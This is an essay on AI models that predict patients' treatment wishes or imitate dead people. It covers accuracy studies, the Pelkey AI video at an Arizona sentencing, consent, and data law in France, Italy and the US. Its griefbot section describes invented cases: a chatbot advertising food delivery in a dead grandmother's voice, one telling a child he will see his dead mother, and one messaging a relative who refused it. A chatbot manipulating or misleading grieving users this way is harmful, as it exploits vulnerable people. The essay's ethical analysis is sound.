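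*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if the patient left relevant evidence about her wishes, her family and doctors can use it without a model, and if she didn't, the model has nothing useful to learn from. This argument is weaker when the evidence exists but is scattered. S might have mentioned her grandfather's feeding tube in three messages over eight years, and no relative would find them in a night. But software could find those messages and show them to the family without predicting anything, which would expose less of her life than a model that answers any question.

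An exhausted family may defer to a language model because it sounds confident even when its predictions are uncertain. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to state its uncertainty. Records can also be misleading. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order refusing resuscitation, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes this partly to historical mistrust of medicine. A model could misinterpret that mistrust as a wish to be kept alive in any condition, though the same paper expects models built from one patient's own data to do much better.

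### How accurate the predictors are

No hospital has published a test of a full P4 on incapacitated patients. The largest related test is Starke and colleagues' *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographics, one added the kind of data found in health records, and one added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted the answers better than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%.

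This result is useful, but it covers only one yes-or-no question, and the models weren't language models trained on anyone's messages. The score is also less impressive if most participants gave the same answer. The main finding, that partners did worse than the models, holds even for the model that used only demographics. So there is currently a better case for replacing a relative's guess with a statistical prediction than for collecting the patient's emails.

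*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient chose repeatedly between two treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 predicted about 70% of the choices it hadn't seen. A current model might do better, since GPT-4 is several generations old, but real patients may be less consistent than synthetic ones and therefore harder to predict.

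*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine in Singapore, reports a higher figure of 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. This matches 13 out of 15, so the sample may have been small. Agreement is also easier to achieve than correct prediction if people see the system's suggestion before giving their own view, because a sensible suggestion can persuade them.

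Testing on real patients is harder. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes plans by a researcher named Ahmad to test models on patient data from Harborview, a hospital in the University of Washington's network. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. People who recover may view aggressive treatment more favourably than those who died would have, so the test could make a model that favours treatment look more accurate than it is.

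Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest that researchers ask people who are likely to lose capacity soon about their preferences, predict their answers using only earlier data, and ask them again if they recover. This is a better test, and relatives could make predictions for the same patients. Earp and colleagues are still working on their own prototype and haven't formally tested it.

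### Christopher Pelkey's statement in court

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey at a red light in Arizona, and a jury later convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey addressed the court in words she had written. The likeness said it was an AI recreation, then told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

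The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and found that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" fitted what he had heard about his character that day. He then imposed the maximum sentence, ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

Horcasitas appealed. The state and the family argued that the video clearly credited Wales as its author and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The judges objected to the synthetic part of the video, though not to the real footage of Pelkey, because it presented his sister's imagined statements as his own (Brown, *AI gave manslaughter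 victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, 2026). The sentencing judge had been told that AI made that part, but the appeals judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error."

Wales gave her account on a panel at Harvard on 27 October, and O'Grady (2026) reported it in November in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*. She had wanted the judge to see her brother as a person and to impose the maximum sentence, but she tried to keep her own anger out of the script and to include only what she was sure he would say. She didn't know whether he would have forgiven Horcasitas or asked for a particular sentence, so she left both out.

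Lang nevertheless drew a conclusion on both points. He took a statement about believing in forgiveness as forgiveness, and he remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. Wales had left both points out because she was unsure about them, but viewers couldn't know that. A sister who says "I don't know if he would have forgiven you" gives the court more accurate information than a likeness that avoids the subject.

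AI supplied only the face and voice of Pelkey's likeness, so it wasn't a personal value model. A model that wrote its own statement from his messages would probably have failed for the same reason, and the defence couldn't have questioned it about how accurately it represented him. The ruling leaves more room for an expert to present a prediction as a prediction, with an error rate. It also lets relatives speak as themselves. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she is ready to read the same words aloud at the new sentencing, which will be before the same judge but has no date yet.

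### Consent from the dead and from those who talk to them

Some companies sell chatbots that imitate dead people and can keep talking for years. In 2024 the Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska published *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, which examines these services through three invented cases.

- A woman uploads her dead grandmother's messages to a service called MaNana. The grandmother never agreed to this. When the free premium trial ends, the chatbot starts recommending a food delivery company in the grandmother's voice.
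- A dying mother leaves a chatbot called Paren't for her eight-year-old son. It comforts him at first, but then suggests that he will soon see her in person.
- An elderly father secretly buys a twenty-year subscription to a service called Stay, so that a chatbot of him can keep his adult children company. One child doesn't want it and gets a stream of messages from it anyway. The other uses it, finds it exhausting, and can't end the contract their father signed.

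Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish the person whose data goes into the chatbot from the person who talks to it, and they want consent from both. They also recommend limiting these services to adults, making clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and giving people a dignified way to retire a chatbot, such as a digital funeral.

The father's case is the best argument for requiring both consents. He agreed to everything, so his model would not have broken a law that protected only the person modelled. The rule also applies to people other than grieving relatives. In the Arizona courtroom, Pelkey had agreed to nothing, and Horcasitas, whom the likeness addressed directly, could hardly leave.

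The little evidence on public attitudes supports asking the person modelled. In a survey that the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki published in 2023, 58% of American respondents found it acceptable to recreate a dead woman digitally if she had consented, but 3% did if she had refused. Most respondents didn't want to be recreated themselves. The survey doesn't show what people think when the dead person left no instructions, which is the usual situation.

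Attitudes to medical models may be different, because somebody has to choose a treatment whether or not there is a model. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people in four workshops trained a prototype AI agent to act as their proxy in planning future care. Some liked the idea of an agent that would defend their wishes, provided a human signed off on the decision. People may mainly want the right answer, whether it comes from a person or a model. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning how often relatives guess wrong.

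### What the law gives the dead

The GDPR still covers a patient in a coma because she is alive. A hospital can use her medical records to treat her without her consent, but it would struggle to justify searching her messages, which also contain her friends' private information. When she dies, the GDPR stops applying to her data, and each EU country may make its own rules.

France lets people leave instructions about storing, deleting or sharing their data after death, and name someone to carry them out. A company can't override these instructions in its terms of use. If there are no instructions, the heirs can get the data they need to settle the estate and can have accounts closed. In Italy, anyone with an interest of their own, a wish to protect the dead person or a good family reason can exercise most GDPR rights on that person's behalf, unless the person forbade it in writing.

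Suppose a widow in Rome wants a chatbot of her husband, but their daughter wants his messages deleted. Both have family reasons, and the Italian rule gives neither priority. In France, the husband could have settled the matter by leaving a single instruction, but few people do. Italian law also makes it easier for relatives to get the material. In 2021, a Milan court ordered Apple to help the parents of a young chef recover photos and recipes from his account for a project in his memory.

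In the United States, nearly every state has adopted a uniform law on access to digital assets. Under this law, a choice the person made in a service's own settings overrides their will, which overrides the terms of service. An executor can't read the contents of private messages unless the person consented, and can't use their access to the account to impersonate the person. The impersonation rule might cover a chatbot that writes to a dead person's friends from that person's account, but it probably doesn't cover one that answers questions on a laptop. The law also doesn't restrict a widow who has her own copies of her husband's messages.

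The same law covers people who have lost capacity. Someone acting under a power of attorney can read a patient's messages only if the power of attorney expressly allows it. A relative who can make decisions about a patient's treatment therefore may not be allowed to supply the data for her P4.

| Law | What it covers | Who decides after death | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, data protection act | Personal data | The person's instructions, otherwise the heirs within limits | No fixed term |
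| Italy, privacy code | Personal data | Relatives and others with an interest, unless the person forbade it | No fixed term |
| US states, digital assets law | Access to accounts | The person's settings, then the will, then the terms of service | No fixed term |
| California, AB 1836 | Replicas of voice or likeness in films, recordings and similar works | Whoever holds the rights, usually heirs | 70 years |
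| New York, civil rights law | Replicas of performers, and commercial use of a dead person's identity | Heirs or others who hold the rights | 40 years |

California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, sets damages of at least $10,000 for using a replica of a dead person without consent. It protects only people whose name, voice or likeness has commercial value, and New York's law mainly covers performers and others whose identity has such value. Neither law covers a text-only model of an ordinary person's judgement, and replica laws for the living have the same gap. Both laws let heirs approve a replica even if the dead person would have hated it.

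### Who may consent, and for how long

The best basis for both kinds of model is consent that the person gave in advance for a named purpose. Without it, incapacity and death need different rules. Somebody has to decide about S's feeding tube, and without a model they would have less information. A relative who already has authority over her treatment could reasonably allow a narrow predictor, built from material closely related to the decision, if nothing suggests that she would have objected. After a death, nobody has to build a model, and the dead person's silence isn't permission for a chatbot, even though grief is a good reason for a family to want one.

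Relatives who consent on a person's behalf may also benefit from the model's output. A son who stands to inherit shouldn't be the only person choosing which of his mother's emails go into a model used in deciding whether to keep her alive. A hospital could require a second person to approve the selection, or use everything she wrote on the relevant subjects.

A model of someone's values also goes out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. Suppose a model gets 70% of patients right on a yes-or-no question, and 30% then switch their answers, whether or not the model was right about them. Its accuracy falls to

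$$0.7\times 0.7+0.3\times 0.3=58\%$$

which isn't much better than a coin toss. Relatives' knowledge goes out of date too, but a relative who visited last month may have noticed the change.

Illness can change what people want. For example, a retired teacher might have written in emails that she would rather die than live with dementia. She now has dementia but enjoys music and her lunch, and she catches pneumonia. A model built from her old emails would predict that she would refuse antibiotics. Earp and colleagues think doctors should also ask about a patient's present attitudes, as far as she can express them. The model can't settle whether her earlier or present wishes should count for more, because it was built only from the earlier ones.

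It would be sensible to ask the person to confirm or correct a medical model every few years and after any serious diagnosis. If she hasn't done so for five years, doctors should treat the model's answers as old evidence. The hospital should stop using the model as soon as she can decide for herself again, and delete it when she dies, because it no longer has a purpose.

Models of the dead can't be updated. A daughter can ask a chatbot of her father whether he would have liked her new husband, and it may make a fair guess. If she asks it in 2045 how he would vote, it will apply his old opinions to parties and problems he never knew, and nobody can check the answer. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death, which would be a reasonable upper limit for a chatbot. Within that limit, its users should have to renew it every year, so that it shuts down by default when they stop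 wanting it.
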